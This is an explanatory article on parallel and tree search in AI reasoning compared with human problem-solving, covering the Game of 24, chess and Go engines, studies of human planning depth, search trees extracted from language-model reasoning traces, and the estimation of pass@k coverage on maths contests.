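# Parallel search in AI reasoning, human problem-solving, and how the difference is measured

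## What searching in parallel means

Parallel search means making many attempts at a hard problem at the same time and then reducing them to one answer. It is now a common way to improve the results of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The operator collects ten or a thousand answers from a model, then picks one by counting votes, running tests, or using a second model. People also search for solutions, and psychologists have modelled how they do it since the 1950s, but one person working on a puzzle mostly follows a single line of thought at a time. A machine and a person can therefore reach the same score with very different amounts and kinds of search.

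### How a model produces an attempt

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An attempt is the whole sequence of these steps, from the question to a final answer.

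On hard problems, most current systems write a long reasoning trace, which most papers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Even a single attempt can therefore contain a small search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, illustrates the trace's effect with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. Without a trace, the model answers "sugar cube" at once and then comes up with reasons for it. With a trace, it lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and settles on the coffee bean.

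Researchers disagree about whether such text amounts to reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts a critique by Apple researchers, who described the apparent thinking as an illusion that collapses under simple conditions, with the gold-medal results that such models later achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers can count attempts and check answers without settling this dispute.

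Two attempts at the same question differ mainly because the model draws tokens at random, and each token changes the probabilities of everything after it. Setting a parameter called the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, but even then the answers can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that one model, asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The differences arose because the server processes users' requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. Making the arithmetic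 independent of batch size made all 1,000 answers identical.

This variation makes experiments harder to reproduce, but parallel search depends on it, because a thousand copies of the same wrong answer are no more useful than one.

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. An operator can use more of it by letting one attempt run longer or by making more attempts. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) tries both with agents that search the web. For the first, it raises the number of searches one run may make from 15 to 50 or 100, depending on the model. For the second, it starts several runs on the same question and takes a majority vote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from extra computation at the time of use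 and from training after the initial phase, rather than from larger models alone.

### One puzzle, three searches

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built one of the first problem-solving programs in the 1950s, later described problem-solving as a kind of search (Newell and Simon, 1976). In their account, stating a problem means specifying a test that a solution must pass and a generator that produces candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes. Few generators produce a solution straight away, so a solver with limited resources also has to decide where to look next. Any search therefore has three parts: generating candidates, judging them, and choosing where to continue.

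The Game of 24 is small enough to show how the parts of a search work. The player must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each exactly once, to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which made the game a standard test for language models, uses the example 4, 9, 10 and 13. According to *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), any four numbers can form nearly 13,000 distinct expressions. An ordinary program can check them all in a moment, but a language model that writes out its arithmetic cannot. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023 that has long since been overtaken, solved only 4% of a set of harder puzzles with a written chain of thought, according to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023).

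Parallel sampling means making several attempts independently. *BatchParScale* (2026) describes this, followed by some form of aggregation, as the most common way to run a model in parallel. Suppose three attempts at the puzzle start together. One ends with 4 + 10 + 13 − 9 = 18, another with 9 + 13 + 10 − 4 = 28, and the last with (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. A vote could not choose between them because all three totals differ, but simple arithmetic is enough to identify the correct one.

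In sequential sampling, the model makes one attempt at a time and can use its earlier attempts in each new one. It first writes 4 + 10 + 13 − 9 = 18, which is too low. It then tries multiplication and writes 4 × (13 − 9) + 10 = 26, which is too high. Next, it keeps the useful step, 13 − 9 = 4, and changes the rest to get (10 − 4) × 4 = 24.

In tree search, the model evaluates partial solutions. From the four starting numbers it proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. It then labels each set of remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" according to whether it could still lead to 24. The search drops 10, 13 and 13, which cannot reach 24. From 4, 4 and 10 the model proposes further steps, among them 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. Searching this way takes many model calls. According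 to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the search in the original experiment visited about 70 positions and made four calls at each, or about 280 in total.

Each method can fail in a different way. A model searching in parallel cannot use the mistakes in one attempt to improve another, and extra attempts help least on problems it rarely solves. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation. When a model works sequentially, an early error can affect every later step, as Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025). Tree search relies on the labels given to branches, so wrongly labelling a branch "impossible" can cut off the only path to a solution.

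Working systems often mix the methods. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) reviews several techniques, including one that stops sampling once the answers agree strongly enough, one that divides computation between fresh attempts and revisions based on the problem's predicted difficulty, and one that finds the first faulty step in an attempt and restarts just before it. These are all rules for choosing where to look next, which plain parallel sampling lacks.

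### How people search, alone and together

Simon and Newell also applied the idea of search to human thinking. *Human Problem Solving*, their statement of the theory as of 1970, argues that a person turns a task into a problem space: a set of possible states of knowledge, one of which contains the solution. Operators are moves from one state to another, such as adding two numbers or moving a disc. Heuristics are rules of thumb for picking a promising state and move, and they let the solver ignore most of the space.

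A common heuristic is means-ends analysis, in which the solver compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces it. A person could solve the same Game of 24 puzzle this way. One of the numbers is 4, so the solver needs a 6 to multiply it by. The remaining numbers are 9, 10 and 13. Ten is too large by 4, and 13 − 9 makes 4. The solution is 4 × (10 − (13 − 9)) = 24, and the solver has reached it by following a single line of reasoning without exploring any alternatives.

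Simon and Newell's example was the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and the solver is told that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. By their estimate, a person who tried five assignments a minute would need a month, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. They start with the column that leaves the least choice, where 5 + 5 gives T = 0 and a carry of 1. This helps to fix another letter, and so on. The heuristic settles six letters without trial and error. People who solve the puzzle fill in the letters in roughly that order, which is good evidence that they search selectively and step by step.

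The limits of memory leave people little alternative to following one line of search at a time. Simon and Newell estimated that short-term memory (roughly what psychologists now call working memory) holds about seven symbols, and that storing one symbol in long-term memory takes five to ten seconds. People thinking aloud pass through about ten states of knowledge a minute. At that rate, working through the 13,000 expressions of a Game of 24 puzzle would take over twenty hours. A computer can keep a list of half-explored positions and return to whichever looks best, but a person who tried this would spend most of the time memorising the list. People therefore tend to carry on from where they are and back up only when they run into serious trouble. Simon and Newell knew of no laboratory behaviour that looked like one person rapidly searching separate parts of a problem space at once.

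The claim covers only deliberate search, not the early stages of sight and hearing, which run in parallel. The detailed evidence came from only three tasks (chess, logic proofs and letter arithmetic), all highly structured. Critics also objected that the theory starts with a problem space already in place and does not explain how a person arrives at one, and Simon and Newell conceded that they had only fragmentary answers. The omission matters because a better problem space can remove the search entirely. For example, to find the smallest number of matches in a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players, a person could try to list the possible draws, or could notice that every match eliminates one player, so any draw takes 108 matches.

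In 1976 Newell and Simon treated computers as serial too. They reasoned that a machine with scarce resources could be treated as if it did one thing at a time, and they excluded machines that could search an ever-growing tree in parallel without slowing down. A data centre that runs thousands of attempts at once is closer to the machines they excluded, but it still falls short because a tree that doubles at every step soon outgrows any fixed number of processors.

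Groups of people have long searched in parallel. Rival laboratories test different treatments for the same disease, and mathematicians in different countries try different approaches to the same conjecture. Unlike independent samples from a model, these people also talk, publish and warn each other about dead ends. Parallel searches in software can share findings too. Newell and Simon describe HEARSAY, an early speech-recognition program in which searches for sounds, words, grammar and meaning ran side by side and posted their findings on a shared "blackboard". One search could then use another's findings to rule out whole classes of hypotheses. A thousand independent attempts by a model are more like a thousand people working in separate rooms, so it is odd to compare them with a single person.

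### Reading a result

Coverage is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. It can rise substantially with more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software faults to repair. The model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt was correct for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

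Aggregation turns many attempts into one answer, by voting, picking the best or writing a synthesis. Voting works when the right answer is the most frequent one, but Yang and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when many attempts share the same mistake. Picking the best requires a verifier, which is whatever judges an attempt, such as a test suite, a program that checks proofs, another model or a person. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports that a verifier that reads all the candidates together gives more reliable scores than verifiers that read them one by one. A score that counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded assumes perfect picking, so *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) treats such scores as an upper bound on how well a system would perform in use.

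The harness is the software around a model that manages its context, tools and retries; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same thing "scaffolding". Changing the harness can change a score even when the model stays the same. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks under specified conditions. The Game of 24 experiments did not have one in this sense. Their puzzles came from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, which orders them by difficulty but does not show what share a particular group would solve under the model's conditions.

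To compare a machine's search with a person's, we need to know what the system searched and in how many attempts, whom or what the researchers compared it with, and what the score measures. In Brown and colleagues' work on software repair, the system searched among up to 250 candidate fixes for each fault. The researchers compared it with another machine, so the result doesn't show how programmers would have done. The 56% score is coverage, the share of faults for which at least one candidate fix was correct. It is also the share of faults that would be repaired only if the user already has tests that can tell a good fix from a bad one. Without such tests, the user still has to choose among up to 250 candidates for each fault.

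## Board games, where human and machine search can be compared directly

Board games such as chess and Go have a known set of legal moves at every turn and a clear result. In the terms of Simon and Newell's problem space, board positions are the states and legal moves are the operators. Researchers can therefore compare a person's search with a program's by how many moves each considers, how many turns ahead each looks, and how each values the positions it reaches. They can measure these exactly in a program, but psychologists have to infer them in a person from speech, eye movements and choices of move.

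### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Chess programs have long combined an evaluation function, which scores a position, with a search function, which looks ahead. Alan Turing proposed the combination in a 1952 paper, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs. A simple evaluation function adds up the pieces on each side. Its score would not reflect that the opponent is about to capture a queen, so the program also has to examine the moves that could follow.

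Minimax is the classic rule for choosing a move by search. The program follows every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to a chosen depth, then evaluates the final positions. Working backwards, it gives each earlier position the highest value among the positions that follow it if the program is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is. The resulting value of the current position is the best result the program can force, assuming the evaluations are right.

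The number of possible lines of play grows exponentially with search depth. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. Looking four moves ahead for each side means searching eight plies, where a ply is one move by one player. That gives 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion, lines of play.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same answer as a full search but skips lines that cannot affect it. Suppose the program can play A or B. Move A allows two replies, worth 3 and 6 to the program. The opponent would pick the reply worth 3, so A is worth 3. The program then examines one reply to B and finds that it is worth 2. It can stop there, because B is worth at most 2 and A is already better. The method is named after the two bounds the program tracks as it searches. Alpha is the result the program is already sure of, and beta is the result the opponent can hold it to.

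How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine every reply to A as well. If the program always tries the best move first, it only has to show that its chosen moves reach a certain value against every reply, and that the opponent's best replies hold it to that value whatever it plays. Showing each requires examining all 35 moves for one side and a single move for the other, so over eight plies each takes 35⁴ lines, about 1.5 million. The two sets share one line, so the total is about 3 million lines instead of 2.25 trillion.

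Good programs get close to ideal pruning. They search one ply deep, then two, then three, store the best move found at each position, and try that move first in the next round. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move tried is the best one at more than 90% of positions. A program with ideal pruning can look twice as far ahead as one with plain minimax in the same time.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined this kind of search with special hardware that examined many branches in parallel. IBM put its speed at about 200 million positions a second, or roughly 36 billion in the three minutes or so that tournament players have on average for each move.

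### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo

This approach worked poorly in Go because the first player can choose among 361 points and programmers struggled to write an evaluation function that could tell a good position from a bad one. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, does not need to examine every move. It builds a tree through repeated simulations, each with four steps. The program follows promising moves from the current position to the edge of the tree, adds a new position there, estimates its value, and adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path. Early versions made this estimate by playing the game to the end with quick, partly random moves.

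AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built, added two neural networks. One suggests likely moves, and the other estimates who is winning, an estimate that AlphaGo combined with the results of quick play-outs. At each step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest score under this formula:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, and P is the probability that the first network gave the move before any search. N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n is the number of those that chose this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves that look plausible but have had few simulations, and it shrinks as they get more.

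Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three moves, and c is 1. Move A has won 60% of its 80 simulations and started with a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66. Move B has won 50% of its 15 and started at 0.3, so it scores 0.69. Move C has won 40% of its 5 and started at 0.2, but its second term is 0.33, so it scores 0.73 and the program tries it next. If that simulation ends in a loss, C's score drops to 0.62 and the program tries B. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most simulations.

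In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Plaat recalls that experts had expected play at this level to be at least ten years away.

### What chess masters look at

A person who considers ten states of knowledge a minute, as Simon and Newell estimated, would get through about thirty positions in the three minutes Deep Blue needed to search 36 billion. Direct studies of chess players suggest similarly small numbers. In work published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move. Even the grandmasters rarely mentioned more than about a hundred positions. They chose better moves than weaker players but did not look much further ahead.

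In a study published in 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon looked for the source of chess skill in what players see. They showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master correctly placed far more pieces than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have memorised many familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that recognising a chunk brings plausible moves to mind. A master can then limit the search to a few promising moves.

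AlphaGo's first network does a similar job by giving most moves a low probability. *Pattern Recognition and Selective Search*, a preprint, compares AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, with human chess experts and finds that both rely mainly on recognising patterns and searching selectively. AlphaZero still searches far more, running about 10,000 simulations for a move.

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued in 1992 that Chase and Simon were wrong to attribute most chess skill to recognition, and offered a theory that gave search the main role. *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, a reply to Holding, accepts that the original theory underestimated the size of chunks and how fast players store them in long-term memory, but rejects his other criticisms. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* suggests how recognition could help search directly. Experts' stored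 patterns have slots that they can quickly fill with the details of a new position, which makes up for some of what they lose when they try to visualize a board. On this account, players who are better at recognition would also tend to search deeper, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two using playing strength alone.

### Inferring how far people look ahead

Chess is also too complex for psychologists to build a model that predicts individual players' moves well. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row, in any direction, wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can play it from memory.

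Their model of a player scores a position on a few features: pairs and threes that could still become fours, completed fours, and closeness to the centre. To search, it evaluates every legal move and discards those that score too far below the best. It then follows the line that currently looks best for both sides, extends it by one move, updates the values of the earlier positions by minimax, and repeats. After each round it has a fixed chance of stopping. To reproduce human mistakes, the model also adds random noise to its evaluations, leaves some features out, and occasionally picks a move at random.

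Because the researchers could not observe the search tree in a person's head, they looked for the model settings that made each participant's recorded moves most probable. They then ran the model with those settings and measured the length of its best line. A planning depth of five therefore means that the person's choices resemble those of a program that searches this way and has a best line of about five plies.

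The method has some independent support. The fitted models predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit them, far more than a random choice among the empty squares would. The size of the model's search tree correlated only moderately with how long people took to move (0.35), and the squares in its search resembled those that ten players looked at. The researchers also compared the model with 22 alternatives and found that a model needed a feature-based evaluation, tree search and lapses of attention to account for people's choices.

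Thirty participants practiced over five sessions, and their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, where a 90-point lead means scoring about 63% against the weaker player. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked features. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, people also planned deeper and overlooked fewer features with experience. When the researchers varied the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds a move, people planned deeper with more time but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features.

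Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study by van Opheusden and colleagues in the old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead. They credit it with showing that depth of search grows with skill in what they call a relatively simple game. The study's memory experiment also points to a role for recognition, since experienced players were better at rebuilding the features that the model uses to evaluate a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise those features faster, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time and search deeper. They also expect that knowledge of features would account for more of an expert's advantage in chess, where many useful features are far from obvious.

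The estimated depths, between four and six plies, are less certain than their increase with expertise. They exceed what participants said about their own planning and what some earlier studies found. The model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, which people seem to avoid. Adding a rule that stops the search once the decision is unlikely to change lowered the estimated depths, but they still increased with expertise.

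### How people approach a game they have never played

Most people lack expertise in most of the problems they face. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues studied more than 1,000 people using 121 games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games resembled noughts and crosses but varied in board size, the number of pieces a player could place per turn, and the winning condition. In some games, a player who completed a line lost.

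In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely each side was to win. The researchers' model assumes that each person imagines a few complete games between two simple players and counts the results. Each player looks one move ahead, prefers moves that advance its own line or block the opponent's, and chooses partly at random. The model explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A version that searched to a depth of about five explained 65%, and Monte Carlo tree search explained 60%. Five to seven imagined games per person best fitted the spread of people's answers.

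This is close in form to parallel sampling followed by aggregation. The imagined games are independent, none of them branches, and the answer comes from combining their results. The model doesn't require a person to imagine the games at the same time, and given the limits of memory, people probably imagine them one after another. The model also uses about 500 times fewer position evaluations than the deeper search. It saves them by considering very little at each turn rather than by stopping early, since an imagined game can run to its end.

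These results are somewhat hard to reconcile with the depths of four to six plies from the four-in-a-row experiments, because most participants in those experiments also had little practice. The tasks were different, though, and judging whether a game is fair may require less search than winning it. The two models also measure different things, so their depth estimates are not directly comparable.

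### Search trees in the traces of language models

Unlike people, language models with written reasoning traces leave a record of the moves considered before each choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play the same four-in-a-row game, counting the same model at two effort settings as two. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in all. The analysis covers 9,696 traces from 14 of the models, because the developers of the other 13 release only summaries of the traces.

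Another model, GPT-5, converted each trace into a tree by listing every move explicitly considered in the text, along with the replies to it. If a trace includes a move at one square with two possible replies, and a move at another square with none, the tree has two branches, the first two plies deep and the second one ply deep. When checked against 140 traces transcribed by hand, GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of cases and the whole tree exactly right in 75%, and the typical error was a single move.

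Models that searched more won more often. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers could raise the reasoning effort without changing anything else, and doing so increased both the size of its search trees and its win rate. The extra reasoning text may also have helped in ways other than search, for instance by giving the model more room to read the board correctly.

The search trees were shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across models, about the length of the model's own move and one reply. The model that looked furthest ahead averaged 3.48 plies. Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate, but depth did not after controlling for breadth. The analysis included only 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit from depth.

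Chen and colleagues then asked how the models used the trees they wrote. They kept the type of evaluation from the human study, fitted its weights to each model's moves, and compared four rules for passing values back up the tree. Suppose a trace considers moves A and B, with two replies to each. A leads to a position worth 5, and the replies to it lead to positions worth −2 and 3. B leads to a position worth 4, and the replies to it lead to positions worth 2 and 3. A third legal move, C, leads to a position worth 6 but does not appear in the trace. The rules would score the moves as follows.

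| Rule | What counts towards a move's score | A | B | C | Favoured move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | The ends of the written lines, combined by minimax | −2 | 2 | – | B |
| Myopic | The position right after the move, ignoring the replies | 5 | 4 | – | A |
| Discount | A weighted mix of that position and the minimax value of the replies, here half each | 1.5 | 3 | – | B |
| No-tree | The position right after every legal move, whether or not the trace mentions it | 5 | 4 | 6 | C |

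Each rule turns these scores into probabilities, with higher scores making a move more likely, and the researchers checked which rule gave the highest probability to the moves the models played. One model had too few usable trees, which left 13. For all 13, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule. On turns where only one of the two correctly predicted the move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In the discount rule, the fitted weight on deeper positions fell to nearly zero. The no-tree rule did worse than the myopic one, so the candidate moves listed in a trace do help predict the choice. In the human study, by contrast, models with tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did.

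### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A rule can predict a move without describing how the model chose it, so the researchers also edited traces from three models and checked whether the move changed. A labelling model, Claude Opus 4.7, marked each paragraph as reading the board, analysing a particular move, stating the final decision, or general comment, and recorded how many plies ahead each simulated move lay. The researchers then cut paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model that had written it, and had it answer immediately, with little room for new reasoning.

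Deleting only the final decision from the trace changed the move in at most 2.1% of cases. Also deleting all the analysis of the chosen move changed the three models' moves in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of cases. Deleting the longest analysis of a rejected move instead changed the move in at most 1.2% of cases. The trace therefore affects the choice, at least the part that analyzes the chosen move.

Next, the researchers put back only the paragraphs that discussed the chosen move without mentioning the opponent's replies. The share of moves that changed fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring paragraphs about the opponent's replies lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out longer lines of play but hardly act on them.

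The experiment shows that the deeper text adds little once the shallow text is in place, but it does not settle whether the deeper text shaped the shallow paragraphs. A paragraph that names only the model's own move may contain a verdict, such as that the move looks strong, which the model reached after writing out the replies. In that case, putting the paragraph back would restore the effect of the deeper lines without restoring the lines themselves.

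The myopic rule also takes some account of the opponent's next move. Its evaluation counts threes that a player could complete on the next turn, so a position scores badly if the opponent is about to win. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. A player who notices such threats gets some of the benefit of looking one reply ahead without searching through the possible replies.

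The result also depends partly on the features used in the evaluation. When the researchers replaced the features from the human study with a more general set, the myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model. For three models, however, the weight on deeper positions was low but well above zero (0.21, 0.23 and 0.44), so the claim that they ignore deeper lines entirely is too strong.

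### Comparing 1.78 plies with four to six

The search depths of 1.78 plies for models and four to six for people come from different procedures, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The machine figure is the greatest depth that appears in the text. The human figure is the length of the best line found by a program that imitates a person's choices, and it falls if the program stops searching sooner. For a closer comparison, researchers could extract search trees from what people say while thinking aloud about the same positions, or fit the same hidden-tree model to the moves of both people and machines.

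The people in the learning experiment also had hours of practice, while each model received every position with the same fixed instructions and no record of earlier games. The researchers chose four-in-a-row partly because it is probably rare in training data. The models may therefore be more like the newcomers Collins and colleagues studied, whose judgements also fitted a one-move look-ahead, than like someone who has played a hundred games. Chen and colleagues liken the models' evaluation to that of human novices.

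The conclusion is further limited because 13 of the 27 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lack full traces, so the analysis doesn't show how far their search reached. All 27 date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger models. Four-in-a-row is also only one game, with a small board on which counting threats helps a lot.

The best-supported finding is that, in this game, knowing what the models the researchers could examine wrote about later moves adds little to a prediction of what they will play. Chen and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Language models may be poor at passing values back through a tree when the relevant sentences lie far apart in a long text. They may have learned to react to obvious threats. Or they may be right to give little weight to deeper lines, if they track the board less reliably with each imagined move.

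### Search outside the model and search learned inside it

Work on chess shows that a language model can use deep search when researchers build the search around it or train it to search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly small model, with 2.7 billion parameters, only on written records of games. The model reads a position as text and lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write out the position that follows a move. The estimates in its chess training data came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that uses search.

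This model reached an estimated Elo rating of 2923 without any search of its own. The grandmaster title requires 2500, although ratings from games against engines, like this one, are not directly comparable with human ratings. The model only compares the moves available now, much as the myopic rule does, but it plays very well because its evaluations are so good. Stockfish did some of the search beforehand, by looking ahead in the millions of positions used for training. Shallow search when choosing a move is therefore not in itself a sign of weak play.

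In external planning, ordinary software runs the search and calls the model to evaluate positions. Schultz and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search with a formula like AlphaGo's, and had the model, rather than a chess program, keep track of the board. The software discarded any branch where the model produced garbled text. Searching with 100 simulations a move raised the rating from 2923 to 2988, and 2,000 simulations raised it to 3209, a gain of about 50 points per doubling between 100 and 2,000. The total gain of 286 points corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the version without search. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings with search are inexact, because those versions are too slow to play at the fast time limits used to rate the engines.

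Simulations run in parallel tend to follow the same path and evaluate the same position, because the selection formula depends on the results so far. The usual remedy is to count extra visits to a path while a simulation is still following it, which lowers the score of those moves and steers the next simulation elsewhere. Schultz and colleagues made this effect strongest near the end of the path and halved it with each step back towards the current position, so that simulations spread out over nearby alternatives without abandoning a promising first move. Independent attempts by a language model have no such mechanism, and many of them may repeat the same work.

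In internal planning, the model carries out the search itself in a single stretch of text. The researchers trained the model to write a minimax tree before choosing a move, with values passed back from the ends of the lines to the first moves. It played better when allowed broader and deeper trees. In one position it first favoured a move to d6, but after following three candidate moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The deeper lines changed its choice here, which they rarely seemed to do in the four-in-a-row traces. The models in that tournament had learned to reason in general, whereas this one had been trained on many examples in which the final move followed from the values in the tree. The myopia that Chen and colleagues found is therefore more likely to reflect training than a fixed limit of language models.

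Schultz and colleagues describe a search of 100 to 1,000 moves per decision as comparable to that of human players, whereas traditional engines search up to millions. The smaller search is certainly much closer to the human scale, but at Simon and Newell's count of ten states a minute, a person would need ten minutes to search 100 positions and 100 minutes to search 1,000.

Both forms of planning depended on an engine that could score positions, and most problems outside games have no equivalent. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested external search on tasks such as finding a product on a shopping site, using a language model to estimate from screenshots how close the agent was to its goal. The search examined up to 20 states before each choice and raised the success rate of an agent running GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, from 18.9% to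 26.4%. People succeeded on 89% of the same tasks. The researchers ran the search on copies of real websites, where the agent could go back and try another branch, but on a live site it could not undo an order it had placed.

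## Contest mathematics answered many times over

A half-finished solution in competition mathematics cannot be scored the way chess and Go programs score a half-finished line of play, but a finished one is easy to mark because the answer is short. Researchers therefore often test models on two American contests for secondary-school students. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) had two papers of 15 questions each in 2025, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) also asks for short answers, though some are fractions or other expressions. Software can compare hundreds of answers to a question with one another, or with the official answer, without anyone reading the reasoning.

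An AIME contestant has three hours, or twelve minutes a question, and submits one answer to each question. At Simon and Newell's rate of ten states of knowledge a minute, a contestant could consider about 120 states per question. The studies below give models between one and about two thousand attempts at each question. They compare models only with other models, so their scores have no human baseline.

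### Coverage and how to estimate it

Suppose a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts do not influence one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, which most papers call pass@k, is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.3, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so coverage is 97%. If p is 0.01, coverage after ten attempts is just under 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts.

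Researchers do not know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Simply putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Suppose p is 0.5, so that pass@2 is 0.75, and a researcher makes two attempts. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of 0. Exactly one succeeds half the time, giving 0.75, and both succeed a quarter of the time, giving 1. The average estimate is 0.625, which is below the true value of 0.75.

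Their alternative is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. In the example with two attempts, this formula gives 0, 1 and 1 for the three outcomes, and their average is the true value of 0.75. More attempts make the estimate less noisy. Chen and colleagues made 200 per problem to estimate coverage for up to 100.

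The estimator assumes the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that apply it to the test cases run on a single program, because these are not separate attempts. Systems that plan a varied set of attempts in advance also break the assumption. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), which describes such a system, says this may bias its estimates, but probably only slightly.

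### Why the average rises slowly

On any single question, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. The average over a whole test shrinks much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined both using a family of small, older models called Pythia and 128 competition problems. Each problem followed the exponential curve, but the average followed a power law:

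−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. When coverage is high, the left-hand side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved.

The cause is the mixture of easy and hard problems. Suppose the values of p on a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. On a single problem with p = 0.5, the failure rate after nine attempts is only 0.2%. The easy problems are soon solved, so almost all the remaining failures come from problems where p is close to zero.

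Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the number of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) for p near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The even spread is the case b = 1. A smaller b means that more problems are very hard for the model, so the average improves more slowly. This result also lets researchers forecast the benefit of more attempts with less compute, by estimating the spread of success rates and calculating the curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages.

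A benchmark curve that is still rising at 100 attempts is therefore weak evidence about any particular question, which may need far fewer attempts or far more.

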